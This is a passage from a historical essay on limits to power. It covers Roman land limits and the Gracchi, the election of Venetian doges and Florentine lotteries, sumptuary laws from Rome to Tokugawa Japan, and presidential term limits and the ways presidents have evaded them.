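The relation between generals and soldiers had changed. Many recruits now owned little or no land and looked to their commander for a farm when they left the army. Roselaar (2009), in *Public land in the Roman Republic*, describes how the generals of the first century BC competed for their soldiers' loyalty by handing out land, and bought or confiscated more when the public land ran short. Exceptions to the rules on office were fairly safe as long as soldiers would not follow a general against the city. Once soldiers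 were willing to do so, a general could ignore the rules even without an exception. Long commands made this more dangerous, but I don't think they were the main cause.

### The 500-iugera limit

Much of the land in dispute was *ager publicus*, public land that Rome had taken from defeated enemies. Citizens could occupy and farm it without owning it, and the rich occupied most of it. Ancient writers say that a law of 367 BC forbade anyone to hold more than 500 *iugera*, about 125 hectares. They credit it to the tribune Licinius Stolo. Key to Umbria's *Licinio-Sextian Rogations* recounts Livy's story that voters had re-elected him nine years running before his laws passed. Appian, a Greek historian of the second century AD, adds that nobody could graze more than 100 cattle or 500 sheep on the land.

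Scholars have doubted the date since the nineteenth century because Rome was still small in 367 BC. Roselaar reports an estimate that Rome had about 700,000 usable iugera, much of it private. If 300 senators each occupied 500 iugera, they would take up 150,000, which is just about possible. But herds of the size Appian mentions would need some 1,800 iugera per owner, and there was not enough land for the total of 540,000. Many scholars therefore date the figure of 500 to shortly before 167 BC, when Cato the Elder referred to it in a speech. However, Livy usually reports land laws and mentions none from those years. He also says that officials prosecuted many people in 298 BC for holding more than the legal amount. Roselaar accepts the early date for the limit on land, but not for the limit on animals.

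Scholars also disagree about whether the law covered public land, private land or both. Roselaar argues that it covered both. On her reading, a man who owned 300 iugera and occupied another 400 of public land would have had to give back 200 of the public iugera but could have kept all the land he owned. By the second century many rich men owned more than 500 iugera, so the combined limit had become unenforceable. This would explain how Cato could quote a law that nobody obeyed. The explanation assumes that no senator in 367 privately owned 500 iugera, and there are no records to confirm this.

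According to Livy (7.16), Licinius Stolo was one of the first people to evade his own law. In 357 a court fined him 10,000 bronze coins because he and his son held 1,000 iugera between them. He had released the son from his legal authority so that the two would count as separate holders. The story is suspiciously neat, but the method was real. Plutarch, in *Tiberius and Caius Gracchus*, says that the limit helped the poor for a short time, but then rich men took over their neighbours' plots under false names.

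Tiberius Gracchus, tribune in 133 BC, tried to enforce the limit by having the state take back public land held above 500 iugera and give it to poor citizens in small plots. Mommsen explains in *The History of Rome* that an occupier could keep another 250 iugera for each son, up to 1,000 in all, and that his possession of this land became permanent. A man with two sons could therefore lawfully keep 1,000 iugera, the amount Stolo had been fined for holding.

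The bill's main innovation was a commission of three men to find the surplus land, settle disputes about it and distribute it. Its first members were Tiberius, his brother Gaius and his father-in-law. This probably did not reassure anyone who thought he was building a private following. When another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill, Tiberius had the assembly vote Octavius out of office. He then stood for a second year as tribune, against custom. His opponents said he wanted to be king. A crowd of senators and their attendants, led by the chief priest Scipio Nasica, clubbed him to death along with some 300 of his supporters.

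The commission went on working without him. Archaeologists have found boundary stones bearing the commissioners' names. The number of registered citizens rose from about 319,000 in 131/130 BC to 395,000 six years later. Some historians attribute the increase to the new farms, but better registration could also explain it. The work slowed after 129, when the Senate transferred the power to judge disputes to a consul, who left for a war. Many of the occupiers were Italian allies of Rome, who objected strongly to losing land they had farmed for generations. In 111, a law turned much of the remaining public land into private property.

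The limit on landholding worked best when officials searched for breaches, because an oversized estate came to light only if somebody measured it and asked who really held it. A consul's year, by contrast, ended on a known date.

### Venice and its doge

Venice's highest magistrate, the doge, served for life. Several early doges made their sons co-rulers, until the Venetians forbade this in 1032. Over the next centuries they took away most of the doge's freedom but kept his ceremonial role.

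Each new doge swore an oath, the *promissione ducale*, which limited his powers. For example, he could not open letters from foreign rulers by himself or leave the city without permission. The oldest surviving text dates from 1192. According to History Walks Venice's *The Doge*, early versions ran to about a dozen pages and the last, for Ludovico Manin, to more than three hundred. Special correctors revised the oath after one doge died and before the next took office, so no sitting doge could resist the changes.

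Six councillors, one from each district of Venice, worked beside the doge, and he could do very little without them. A Roman consul could be prosecuted when his year in office ended, but a doge served for life, so from 1501 three inquisitors examined his conduct after his death and could fine his heirs.

The most famous of these limits is the 1268 procedure for electing the doge of Venice. Members of the Great Council, the assembly of the ruling families, alternated between drawing lots and voting over ten stages. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2018) describes the stages.

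| Stage | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot among members of the Great Council aged 30 or over | 30 men |
| 2 | Lot among the 30 | 9 men |
| 3 | Vote by the 9, with 7 approving each name | 40 men |
| 4 | Lot among the 40 | 12 men |
| 5 | Vote by the 12, with 9 approving each name | 25 men |
| 6 | Lot among the 25 | 9 men |
| 7 | Vote by the 9, with 7 approving each name | 45 men |
| 8 | Lot among the 45 | 11 men |
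| 9 | Vote by the 11, with 9 approving each name | 41 men |
| 10 | Vote by the 41, with 25 approving | The doge |

No family could have two members in the same committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him. A chronicle in Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice* describes the first election under these rules. The electors drew balls of wax, some with a slip of parchment inside, and in later rounds an eleven-year-old boy drew for them from a hat. The chronicle gives eight votes rather than nine for the fifth stage. The electors chose Lorenzo Tiepolo, whose father had also been doge.

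Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, calculated how the procedure would work with two disciplined factions. By their formula, a faction with 40 per cent of the Council, which would always lose a simple majority vote, would win about one time in three. A faction with 80 per cent would still lose about 7 per cent of the time. Buying a bare majority of the Council therefore did not guarantee victory, and a sizeable minority that lost one election could still hope to win the next.

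The last stage was less secure. In 1423 Francesco Foscari won 17 of the 41 votes in one ballot and 26 in the next. His supporters had allegedly voted for a candidate nobody wanted, to draw others towards Foscari, and then switched to him together. He served for 34 years, longer than any other doge, until the Council of Ten, a powerful security committee, made him resign.

Doges served 6.85 years on average after 1268, compared with 11.35 before. Mowbray and Gollmann connect the shorter terms with a preference for old candidates, a simple way to limit how long someone holds an office for life. The election procedure did not spread the office very widely. Of the 75 doges elected under it, 70 came from families that already sat in the Great Council in 1297, when the Venetians largely closed it to newcomers.

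In 1355 Doge Marino Falier tried to escape these limits by plotting with some discontented commoners to overthrow the nobles and rule as prince. Several conspirators revealed the plot, and the Council of Ten had him beheaded within days. He had the title and the palace, but he had no troops of his own and controlled no council. His failure is better evidence that the Venetian limits worked than the long years in which no doge tried to seize power.

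### Florence and its bags of names

Florence, at the other extreme, replaced its entire chief executive body, the Signoria, every two months. The Signoria consisted of eight priors and a "standard-bearer of justice". Two advisory colleges, of twelve and sixteen men, changed every three and four months respectively. Filling all these posts required 150 appointments a year.

Florence filled the seats on its three main governing bodies by lot. About every five years, a commission voted on which guild members were fit for office, and officials put the approved names into leather bags, which they kept locked in the church of Santa Croce. When a post fell vacant, a notary drew names until he found someone eligible. *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) reports that a man could not return to the same office for twelve months or enter another of the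 three bodies for four months, and that his relatives had to wait eight months after his term. A man was also ineligible if he had died, owed back taxes or was under age. *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) shows a slip drawn in 1431 for Zanobi Strozzi, who was nineteen, eleven years too young.

For several decades this kept any family from holding the government for long. But it was open to manipulation, because officials called *accoppiatori* sorted the names into the bags, and they had sometimes preselected candidates as early as the 1340s. Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview* explains that from about 1387 the Florentines also drew some priors from a special small bag, which held the names of men the ruling group trusted. The Medici later manipulated the selection far more thoroughly.

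Wars in the 1420s had left Florence short of money. Cosimo de' Medici, a banker, became the city's largest lender and built up a following through loans and favours. His rivals had him exiled in 1433, but they had not secured control of the bags from which officeholders' names were drawn, and the priors who took office in September 1434 turned out to be friendly to him. They called an assembly, which set up an emergency commission that brought him home.

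Cosimo's supporters did not repeat the mistake. New accoppiatori picked the names for the Signoria by hand, so that the notary drew from a short list of safe men. By a rough calculation, opponents with 40 of every 100 names would win at least five of the nine seats in about 27 per cent of drawings. With six drawings a year, they would have an 84 per cent chance of winning a majority at least once in any year. If the accoppiatori cut their share to 10 names in 100, opponents could expect a majority about once in two centuries, even though the draw itself was still fair.

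The Medici themselves seldom held office, so term limits and waiting periods hardly affected them. In 1455 the Florentines went back to a full lottery for offices. Three years later Cosimo's allies called another assembly, with armed men around the square, and regained control over which names could be drawn, evidently because they thought the regime was not safe without it.

Belloc and colleagues compared records of office with tax records to see how the change affected the financial gains from office. Before the Medici, the drawings were effectively random, which allows a test of cause and effect, and office apparently did not make men richer. Under the Medici, each extra term was associated with a rise of 2.85 percentiles in the wealth ranking of 1457 and 4.54 in that of 1480. These figures do not prove that office caused the gain, because the drawings were no longer random. But the city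 also began to pay members of the Medici party higher interest on their loans than it paid other citizens, which looks very much like a reward.

### Why Venice lasted longer

The Venetians used their procedure for 529 years, whereas one family had gained control of the Florentine lottery after little more than a century. Historians have offered several reasons for the difference.

One is the unity of Venice's ruling class. A Venetian noble sat in the Great Council for life and his sons could follow him, so he did not need a patron to keep his place, whereas a Florentine had to get through a new vote every few years and benefited greatly from a friend among the officials. Venice also seems to have had weaker clans than some of its neighbours. Molinari contrasts it with Genoa, where clan rivalry was so bitter that the city repeatedly called in outside rulers. In a sense, the Venetian nobles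 already controlled the state as a group, and they guarded against any one of them taking it over.

Belloc and colleagues put more weight on money. In 1427 the richest 0.1 per cent of Florentine households held about 14 per cent of the city's liquid wealth, as much as the bottom 90 per cent together. When war emptied the treasury, the government had to borrow from the people it most needed to restrain. This explains Cosimo's opportunity well, but not why he could make his control permanent.

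The design of the two lotteries helps explain that. In Venice the first electors were drawn straight from the whole Council, and committees formed and dissolved during a single election, so there was no list to edit beforehand. In Florence a handful of officials prepared the names long before the drawing. The two-month term probably made matters worse, since no prior served long enough to rival a man whose influence continued from one term to the next.

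Geography also mattered. Venice stood in a lagoon that no enemy army crossed until the end of the Republic, while foreign troops repeatedly intervened in Florentine politics. After expelling the Medici in 1494, the Florentines set up a Great Council of more than 3,000 members on the Venetian model and stopped drawing names from the bags. In 1502 they elected a standard-bearer for life, Piero Soderini. This government had removed the old weak point, but a Spanish army brought the Medici back in 1512, and in 1532 they became dukes. The Venetians kept electing doges until Napoleon's army reached the lagoon in 1797.

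## Sumptuary laws from Rome to the eighteenth century

Roman limits on office and land, such as the ten-year wait for a second consulship, did not stop nobles from using their money to impress people at dinners. From the early second century BC, lawmakers therefore also restricted what nobles could serve. Such measures are *sumptuary laws*, which restrict spending on or display of clothing, food, feasts or similar goods. Governments in medieval and early modern Europe passed well over a thousand of them, and the rulers of Japan passed many more.

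Some of these laws restrained powerful people, while others protected them from imitation by those just below them. It is often hard to tell from a law's stated purpose which it did.

### Gold, purple and carriages

In 215 BC, the year after Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae, the tribune Oppius carried a law that barred women from owning more than half an ounce of gold, wearing a multicoloured dress, or riding in a two-horse carriage within a mile of a town except for a religious ceremony. Twenty years later two tribunes proposed to repeal it. Livy describes women filling the streets and asking every man on his way to the Forum to support repeal.

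The consul Cato defended the law, arguing that when all women dressed alike, none need be ashamed of being poor. Without it, he said, rich wives would wear what nobody else could afford, and the others would ruin their husbands trying to keep up. The tribune Valerius replied that the law was an emergency measure and the emergency was over. He pointed out that men wore purple, and that the wives of Rome's Latin allies drove through the city wearing gold while Roman wives followed on foot. The next day the women surrounded the houses of two tribunes who were blocking the repeal, and stayed until the tribunes gave way.

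Livy wrote these speeches himself, nearly two centuries later. *The Battle Between History and Myth* notes that scholars disagree about whether the lex Oppia was a sumptuary law or a temporary way to raise money for the war. Cato's argument for equal limits is serious, but he applied it to women, who could not hold office, while the men who ran the city could still wear purple. At most, the law limited how far a great family could advertise itself through its wives and daughters.

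### Dinners and votes

The banquet laws came closer to limiting political power. The lex Orchia, of about 182 BC, limited the number of guests. In 161 the Senate made leading citizens who entertained one another at a spring festival swear to spend no more than 120 *asses* (small bronze coins) on each dinner, not counting vegetables, bread and wine. The lex Fannia followed that year and, according to *Sumptuariae Leges*, allowed no fowl except one unfattened hen. The lex Didia of 143 extended these rules to all Italy and made guests liable as well as hosts.

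Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation), gives the spending limits of this law and its successors.

| Law | Festivals | Weddings | Other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannia, 161 BC | 100 asses | – | 30 asses on ten days a month, otherwise 10 |
| Licinia, probably 103 BC | 100 asses | 200 asses | 30 asses |
| Sulla's law, about 81 BC | 300 sesterces | – | 30 sesterces |
| Julia, 18 BC | 300 sesterces | 1,000 sesterces | 200 sesterces |
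| Edict of Augustus or Tiberius | up to 2,000 sesterces | – | – |

A hundred asses were worth between 25 and 40 sesterces, depending on the exchange rate, so the festival limit rose at least fiftyfold in under two centuries. Lawmakers evidently raised it as dinners became more expensive. Hosts also evaded the rules. Imperium Romanum, a popular history site, reports that some served a rooster instead of the permitted hen and found it tasted better. In a line preserved by Gellius, the satirist Lucilius urged people to evade the Licinian law.

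Roman senators may have limited their own banquets because feasts won votes. Radulova (2020), in *Crisi dei mores e/o crisi della struttura sociale?*, reads the sumptuary laws alongside the laws against electoral bribery. She argues that the old ties between patrons and their dependants weakened after the second century BC, so politicians looked for new ways to attract voters. On this view, the banquet laws were meant to stop them from using their wealth to win office. The best support is a law of Antius, from the 70s BC or soon after, which forbade magistrates and magistrates-elect to dine out except with certain people. A law aimed only at gluttony would probably not have restricted whose house they dined at.

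Another explanation puts less weight on voters. If one senator gave a magnificent dinner, the others had to match it or look poor, so a common limit saved them all money. Both explanations describe rich men restraining one another as equals, but the same limit could affect them differently. A man from an old family had famous ancestors to recommend him, while a newcomer had mainly his money, and a cap on dinners took away one of the few advantages he could buy.

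### Why Tiberius refused

In AD 22 the aediles, who supervised the markets, complained that people ignored the sumptuary laws and that prices were rising above the legal limits. The Senate referred the matter to the emperor Tiberius. In his reply, which appears in Tacitus's *Annals*, Tiberius asked where he was supposed to begin, with the country houses, the slaves, the silver or the clothes. He said that dinner guests who called for restrictions would be the first to protest if he imposed any. To enforce the laws he would have to disgrace eminent men, and if he failed he would only have advertised vices he could not control. He also thought an ignored law was worse than none, because people who want something not yet forbidden fear a ban, but once they have broken one with impunity they feel neither fear nor shame.

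*Tacitus, modus and mensura, or the right place for senatorial riches* (Maiuro, 2019) identifies this as the last known public debate about luxury at Rome. Six years earlier the former consul Asinius Gallus had defeated another proposal with nearly the reverse of Cato's argument. He argued that excess depends on the owner's fortune, and that men of the highest rank should have whatever they needed for their peace of mind and health.

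By then the political reason for the limits had gone. After Augustus died in AD 14, the Senate took over choosing magistrates from the popular assemblies, and candidates no longer had to spend fortunes on voters. Maiuro shows that the richest men of the early Empire were often far richer than those of the late Republic but politically insignificant by comparison. The Romans had stopped the rich from turning wealth into power without limiting wealth itself, but only because one man now controlled most of the power.

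Tacitus says that extravagant dining declined after AD 69. He credits new senators from the towns and provinces, who kept their thrifty habits, and the plain living of the emperor Vespasian, whom people wanted to imitate. He also mentions fear, since earlier emperors had killed men for being too eminent. Meanwhile emperors had begun to regulate poorer people's food. Le Guennec studies measures from Tiberius to Vespasian that stopped the eating houses of ordinary Romans from selling meat dishes and pastries, though they could still sell vegetables.

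### Equals and inferiors

*The Political Economy of Status Competition* (Desierto and Koyama, 2024) dates the earliest known medieval sumptuary law to 1157, in Genoa. Italian cities' sumptuary laws dealt mainly with women's clothes, weddings and funerals. A preacher complained that some Florentine women spent 60 florins on a pair of shoes, when a skilled worker earned about 37 florins a year. Very few women can have spent anything close to that.

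In Venice most sumptuary laws applied to nobles and other citizens alike, which suited a ruling class that did not want any one family to stand out. In several Italian cities, a man who had not paid his sumptuary fines often could not hold public office.

English sumptuary laws explicitly classified people by rank and wealth. An act of 1363 restricted ploughmen with little property to coarse wool and capped the price of the cloth that craftsmen could wear. A merchant with goods worth £500 could dress like a gentleman with £100 a year from land, so Parliament let merchants dress above their rank if they were rich enough. It repealed the act at its next meeting, in 1365, but later passed similar laws. An act of 1483 reserved even plain cloth of gold for lords, and one of 1510 raised the minimum rank to baron and covered more fabrics.

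Elizabeth I relied on proclamations to regulate dress, issuing at least eight between 1559 and 1597. Parliament repealed the acts of apparel in 1604. Historians usually connect the repeal with a quarrel over whether the king could regulate dress by proclamation alone, so it is not evidence that members of Parliament had come to accept servants wearing silk.

French complaints were similar. One writer objected that minstrels, valets and barbers now wore velvet and gold chains "like princes". French laws entitled informers to a share of the fine, required notaries to report violations and set penalties for judges who failed to enforce the rules.

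The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from the start of the seventeenth century, used both kinds of law. The *Online Appendices* to Desierto and Koyama's article describe limits on merchants and farmers, but a large share of the rules applied to samurai, the warrior class. A great lord could have no more than ten horses and twenty standard-bearers at a wedding, and samurai in the shogun's service could not wear satin. The government passed seven sumptuary laws in 1683 alone. In 1705 it confiscated the entire fortune of Yodoya Tatsugoro, an Osaka merchant, for living above his station. Many lords owed him money, which was probably a large part of the reason. The rule about display did destroy real economic power in this case, but more as an excuse for confiscation than as a limit.

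### The status-threat model

Desierto and Koyama, two economists, set out to explain why such laws multiplied and then disappeared. Their model divides society into an elite and everyone else. Total income is *Y*. The elite takes a share *τ*, through rents or the profits of office, and the rest keep (1 − *τ*)*Y*. Both groups buy ordinary goods, *x*, and, once incomes pass a certain level, status goods such as fine clothes, *l*. Ordinary people care about how much they have, so their satisfaction is *u*(*x*<sub>B</sub>, *l*<sub>B</sub>). The elite cares about the gap:

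*u*(*x*<sub>E</sub>, *l*<sub>E</sub> − *l*<sub>B</sub>).

The elite can widen the gap between their finery and other people's by buying more or by passing a law that limits what others wear. Such a law costs something to maintain, and more if people break it. Violators risk a fine that grows with the amount of finery they wear.

An invented example shows how this produces a rise and then a fall. Suppose the elite can afford 100 units of finery and the commoners would buy 50 without a law, a gap of 50. A law that holds the commoners to 20 and costs the elite 10 units to enforce widens the gap to 70 (90 − 20), so the elite passes it. Later, everyone is richer. The elite can afford 150 units and the commoners 90, a gap of 60. The commoners can now also afford to defy a law, and would still wear 80 units under one. If enforcement costs the elite 30 units, a law would narrow the gap to 40 (120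 − 80), so the elite does better without one.

The model therefore predicts that sumptuary laws become more common as a poor society gets richer, and less common as it gets richer still. It also predicts that this pattern is stronger where the elite takes a smaller share of income, because prosperous commoners there come closer to matching the elite's spending. In a highly extractive state, the rulers can easily outspend everybody. An extension of the model applies the same reasoning to a very rich commercial family such as the Medici, which would have had less need of dress laws.

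### What the data show

To test the first prediction, Desierto and Koyama collected 1,181 European sumptuary laws passed between 1100 and 1850 and compared the number in each country and century with estimates of income per head. Laws were most frequent at middling incomes. Desierto and Koyama report that an extra $100 of income per head went with 2 to 2.5 more laws per century, but that figure leaves out the squared term in their equation, which flattens the slope as income rises. With the term included, an extra $100 at an income of $2,000 goes with about 1.2 more laws. The estimates rest on only 50 observations, and the result is no longer statistically significant when the researchers allow for fixed differences between countries. They do not claim that this comparison proves cause and effect.

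The evidence from Italian cities is better, covering more than 300 laws in over 40 cities between 1100 and 1500. Most of these cities lack good income figures, so Desierto and Koyama used plague outbreaks as a proxy for rising incomes. Plague killed workers, which tended to raise the survivors' wages, and the timing of local outbreaks after the Black Death of 1347–1352 was largely random. They compared changes in the number of laws between cities that had recently had an outbreak and cities that had not.

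Each plague outbreak in the previous two decades was associated with about 0.13 more laws per city in a decade. This is a modest increase of roughly a fifth; the "by 1.2" in the article's text is a ratio, not the number of additional laws. The result is fairly robust, since more and less plague-prone cities had followed similar trends before 1348, and it holds after excluding the Black Death itself, the half-century after it and the worst-hit cities.

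The second prediction has weaker support. Desierto and Koyama divide the cities in three different ways, each of which should separate more extractive governments from less extractive ones.

| Type of city | Extra laws per outbreak | Opposite type | Extra laws per outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not under a despot | 0.139 | Under a despot | 0.085 |
| Early self-governing commune | 0.139 | No early commune | −0.012 |
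| Republic | 0.091 | Not a republic | 0.064 |

All three differences have the expected sign, but if one treats the groups as independent samples, only the difference between communes and other cities is clearly larger than its margin of error. Cities that were not republics still show a significant effect of their own.

Plague might also have led to sumptuary laws without any change in wages. Many people thought it was God's punishment for sin, and banning finery was one way to repent. But this doesn't easily explain why the communes differed from other places, where people presumably feared God just as much.

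A more awkward problem is that the data record the number of laws but not their contents. A rule that stopped patricians from outdoing one another at weddings is counted the same way as one that kept artisans from wearing silk. Republics, where many families shared power, had good reason to pass the first kind, so a large number of laws there is also consistent with an elite policing itself. The study makes a good case that growing prosperity led to sumptuary legislation, but it cannot show whose power the legislation limited.

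### Mystery furs and paid fines

People could get around a list of forbidden goods by inventing something that was not on it. In a comic tale by the fourteenth-century Florentine writer Franco Sacchetti, a notary stops a woman for wearing too many buttons. She tells him that they are not buttons, because they have no shanks and there are no buttonholes. Another woman says that her fur is not ermine but *lattizzo*, which she explains is an animal. The fur also appears in real Florentine records under nearly the same name, and historians still do not know which animal it came from. Carole Frick, quoted in the *Online Appendices*, suspects that the name began as a way around the law. Japanese merchants got around restrictions less visibly, by wearing plain robes with expensive linings.

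Other people broke the rules and paid the fines. In fifteenth-century Savoy, people came to see these fines as a useful tax on luxury. Venice charged 25 ducats, about what the notary who handled the cases earned in fees in eight months. Since the ducat and the florin were worth about the same, that was also roughly two-thirds of a skilled Florentine's yearly earnings. An artisan's family would have found such a fine very hard to pay, while a great merchant could treat it as part of the price of the dress. A flat fine could therefore mean that a law restrained mainly people of modest means, even if it formally applied to everyone equally.

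Some governments sold permission directly. Eighteenth-century Bavaria issued licences for luxurious clothes and fined people who wore them without one, but exempted the nobility at court. A government that depends on such income has little reason to want everyone to obey. In Desierto and Koyama's model, fines that help pay for enforcement slow the decline of sumptuary laws.

Enforcement varied widely. In 1427 Florence could not find citizens willing to serve on its sumptuary board and had to reassign other officials. Historians have found few prosecutions under the English acts, and one survey of 160 wills left by English artisans turned up a single possible violation, a silk girdle. The artisans may have obeyed the law, or most of them may have been unable to afford silk. The strongest evidence of enforcement comes from Wildberg, a small German community whose register of fines survives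 for 1713–14. Desierto and Koyama report that officials there fined 110 of about 1,300 inhabitants in one year. Most of the fines were for small items or calico, a cheap cotton cloth, and the people fined were unlikely to become too powerful to govern.

### Did bans make luxury more attractive?

The essayist Michel de Montaigne argued in 1580 that allowing only princes to eat turbot or wear velvet would make everyone else want these luxuries more. He thought kings should give them up themselves, and that their courtiers would follow.

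His argument works best when a ban partly succeeds. In a town where 100 nobles and 300 merchants wear silk, a stranger in silk has a one in four chance of being noble. If a law frightens off 250 of the merchants, the chance rises to two in three. Silk is then a much better sign of noble rank, which pleases the nobles and benefits the 50 merchants who ignore the law. No merchant would benefit if they all obeyed the ban, and silk would be no better a sign of rank than before if they all ignored it.

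Some scholars reply that a sumptuary law could be useful even when officials seldom enforced it. In Maiuro's summary, Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Anna Plisecka argue that Roman senators used these laws to assert their social primacy as the equestrians, the wealthy order below them, grew richer. The laws stopped when the Senate lost its political power to the emperors. People can learn their expected rank from a public rule about who may wear what, even if no one enforces it. But Tiberius's objection still applies, because if rich men break the law openly and nothing happens, everyone can see that its makers are weak.

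### The end of dress laws

In most of western Europe, sumptuary laws became less frequent after about 1600 and had largely disappeared by the end of the eighteenth century. People still used clothes to mark rank, but fine clothing had become too common and varied to police. Cheap silks were widely available in France, where critics pointed out that people switched to another luxury when one was forbidden. In eighteenth-century England, a ready-made gown cost eight shillings, perhaps a week's wages or less for a working woman. The guilds, which had helped to inspect workshops, were also losing control of trade.

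Governments also began to care more about where cloth was made than who wore it. England's Calico Acts protected domestic weavers from foreign competition and applied to buyers of every rank. In 1776, Adam Smith called it the "highest impertinence and presumption" for rulers to supervise private spending, arguing that they were the greatest spendthrifts in society. Japan kept its sumptuary laws until after the shogunate fell in 1868, then abolished them all at once.

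## Presidential term limits from 1787 to 2026

The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 had to decide how long one person could be president. They knew about rotation in office from Rome and Florence, and from the Articles of Confederation, which barred anyone from serving in Congress for more than three years in any six.

The delegates first voted for a single seven-year term. They expected Congress to choose the president, and they feared that a president who wanted a second term would spend his first one pleasing Congress. Once they had given the choice to separate electors, this concern mattered less, and they settled on four-year terms with no limit on the number.

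### Hamilton, Jefferson and the two-term custom

Alexander Hamilton defended the decision not to limit presidential terms in Federalist 72, one of a series of essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the constitution. He argued that a president who had to leave office no matter how well he governed would have less reason to govern well, and would not start a long project that someone else would finish. A greedy president would steal while he could, and an ambitious one might try to keep his office by force. The country would lose experienced leaders, perhaps in the middle of a war, and policy would change with each new president. It would also have several former presidents "wandering among the people like discontented ghosts".

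Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, thought the lack of rotation in office was one of the constitution's worst faults. He wrote to James Madison that voters would always re-elect a president if the law let them, so the president would in effect serve for life. He also predicted that a president who narrowly lost an election would allege false votes and refuse to leave.

Custom, not law, limited presidents to two terms until 1940. George Washington declined to seek a third term in 1796, and Jefferson later did the same as a matter of principle. Ulysses Grant sought a third term in 1880 but failed to win his party's nomination. Theodore Roosevelt ran for one in 1912 and lost the election. Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940, during the Second World War, and a fourth in 1944. He died in office the following April.

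Congress proposed the Twenty-Second Amendment in 1947, and the states ratified it in 1951. It bars anyone from being "elected to the office of the President more than twice". Someone who has served more than two years of another president's term can win only one election, so the longest possible tenure under the normal rules is ten years. Osborne (2026), in *Can a US president run for a third term?*, traces how an unwritten tradition became a constitutional rule.

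The two-term custom had lasted 144 years without legal force, so most presidents since 1951 would probably have left even without the amendment.

### Porfirio Díaz and "no re-election"

Many Latin American countries went further than the United States by banning immediate re-election or allowing only one term in a lifetime. Mexico tried several versions of these limits. In 1871 General Porfirio Díaz rebelled against President Benito Juárez under the slogan "no re-election" and lost. He rebelled again in 1876, against Juárez's successor, and won. Two years later Mexico amended its constitution to forbid consecutive terms.

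Díaz obeyed and handed the presidency to an ally, Manuel González, in 1880, but he took it back in 1884. Congress and the states then changed the constitution to allow him one consecutive re-election, and in 1890 they removed the limit. He stayed in office until 1911, when a revolution led by Francisco Madero drove him out. Madero had campaigned on the same slogan, "no re-election".

Mexico's revolutionaries banned presidential re-election in their constitution of 1917. Ten years later, politicians loosened the ban so that the former president Álvaro Obregón could return. He won the election of 1928, but an assassin killed him before he took office. Mexico restored the full ban in 1933, and since 1940 every president has left office on time.

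Mexico's ban on presidential re-election restrained individual presidents very effectively, but it did not make the country's politics competitive. The Institutional Revolutionary Party and its predecessors held the presidency for about seventy years. Some political scientists think the ban even helped the party survive, because ambitious politicians stayed loyal while they waited for their turn.

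### How many presidents try to stay

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), by Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, provides the fullest evidence on modern limits. It covers countries that had a presidential term limit at any point after 2000, and identifies 234 occasions in 106 countries when an incumbent's last permitted term was due to expire. The paper describes these as 234 incumbents, but one person can appear more than once. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia appears for 2006, when he succeeded in staying in office, and for 2010, when he failed.

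They counted any formal step as an attempt, such as starting a constitutional amendment or bringing a court case. For less formal proposals, they asked whether the president took concrete steps and whether the proposal caused serious unrest. They therefore included Frederick Chiluba of Zambia, who dropped his amendment the day before it was due in parliament, because he had backed it and his supporters had harassed opponents. They excluded Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina because she never acted on her supporters' talk of a third term, although it brought crowds into the streets.

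By this definition there were 60 attempts, and 40 succeeded. Sixty out of 234 is 26 per cent, so Dixon and Landau's *Constitutional End Games* puts the share at about a quarter. Versteeg and colleagues say "one-third" because they count only presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term. That implies about 180 presidents, though they don't give the number. The other fifty or so presumably lost an election, resigned or died first. The share who tried rises to about half if the strongest democracies are left out.

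Both figures slightly overstate how many presidents tried to keep themselves in power, because in six of the 60 cases the change would have benefited a former or future president instead. In Costa Rica, for example, former president Óscar Arias persuaded the supreme court in 2003 to strike down a lifetime ban so that he could run again.

None of the leaders behind the 60 attempts simply ignored the constitution. An earlier study by Tom Ginsburg, James Melton and Zachary Elkins found nine leaders who did so between 1870 and 1993, seven of them in Latin America. Versteeg and colleagues say the change is partly because most modern strongmen first win office in an election and want to look law-abiding.

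The other reason is that a term limit is unusually clear. Judges can argue for years about whether a government has violated free speech, but anyone can count a president's terms. The Chinese government regularly violates the free-speech clause in its constitution without amending it. Yet when Xi Jinping wanted more than two terms as president, the legislature formally removed the limit in 2018, with 2,958 of 2,964 votes in favour. A strong ruler can still get past a fixed limit, but he has to do it openly and by a certain date.

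### Five ways around a limit

Most presidents tried to change the constitution, although some combined methods. The table gives the main strategy in each case, with counts and success rates from Versteeg and colleagues.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 | Rwanda, 2015 |
| Adopting a new constitution | 5 | 5 | Bolivia, 2009 |
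| Having courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | Nicaragua, 2009 |
| Installing a loyal successor | 6 | 2 | Russia, 2008 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 | Angola, 2002–2012 |

In Rwanda, more than three million people signed petitions asking parliament to let President Paul Kagame run again, and almost 99 per cent of voters approved an amendment allowing it. The amendment shortened the limit for future presidents to two five-year terms. But it first allowed Kagame another seven-year term that did not count toward the new limit, so he could stay until 2034.

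Attempts to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded all sixteen times, while attempts to add a term failed in eleven of fifteen cases. Usually only very powerful presidents try to remove a limit completely, and weaker ones ask for a single extra term, so the difference does not show that asking for more improves a president's chances. The perfect record also seems to depend on how Versteeg and colleagues classified the case of President Bakili Muluzi of Malawi, who first tried to abolish his limit, failed, and then asked for one more term.

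A new constitution can restart a president's term count. Bolivia adopted one in 2009 that allowed two consecutive terms, and in 2013 its constitutional court ruled that President Evo Morales's first term, under the old constitution, did not count. He won again in 2014. This strategy has never failed in court, but few presidents use it because a constitutional assembly is hard to control. For example, Robert Mugabe called for a new constitution in Zimbabwe, and it introduced the country's first presidential term limits.

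The success rate for resets also slightly overstates how often they kept presidents in office. President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal is recorded as a success because he persuaded the country's highest constitutional court that his first term did not count, but he then lost the 2012 election to Macky Sall, who had promised to respect term limits.

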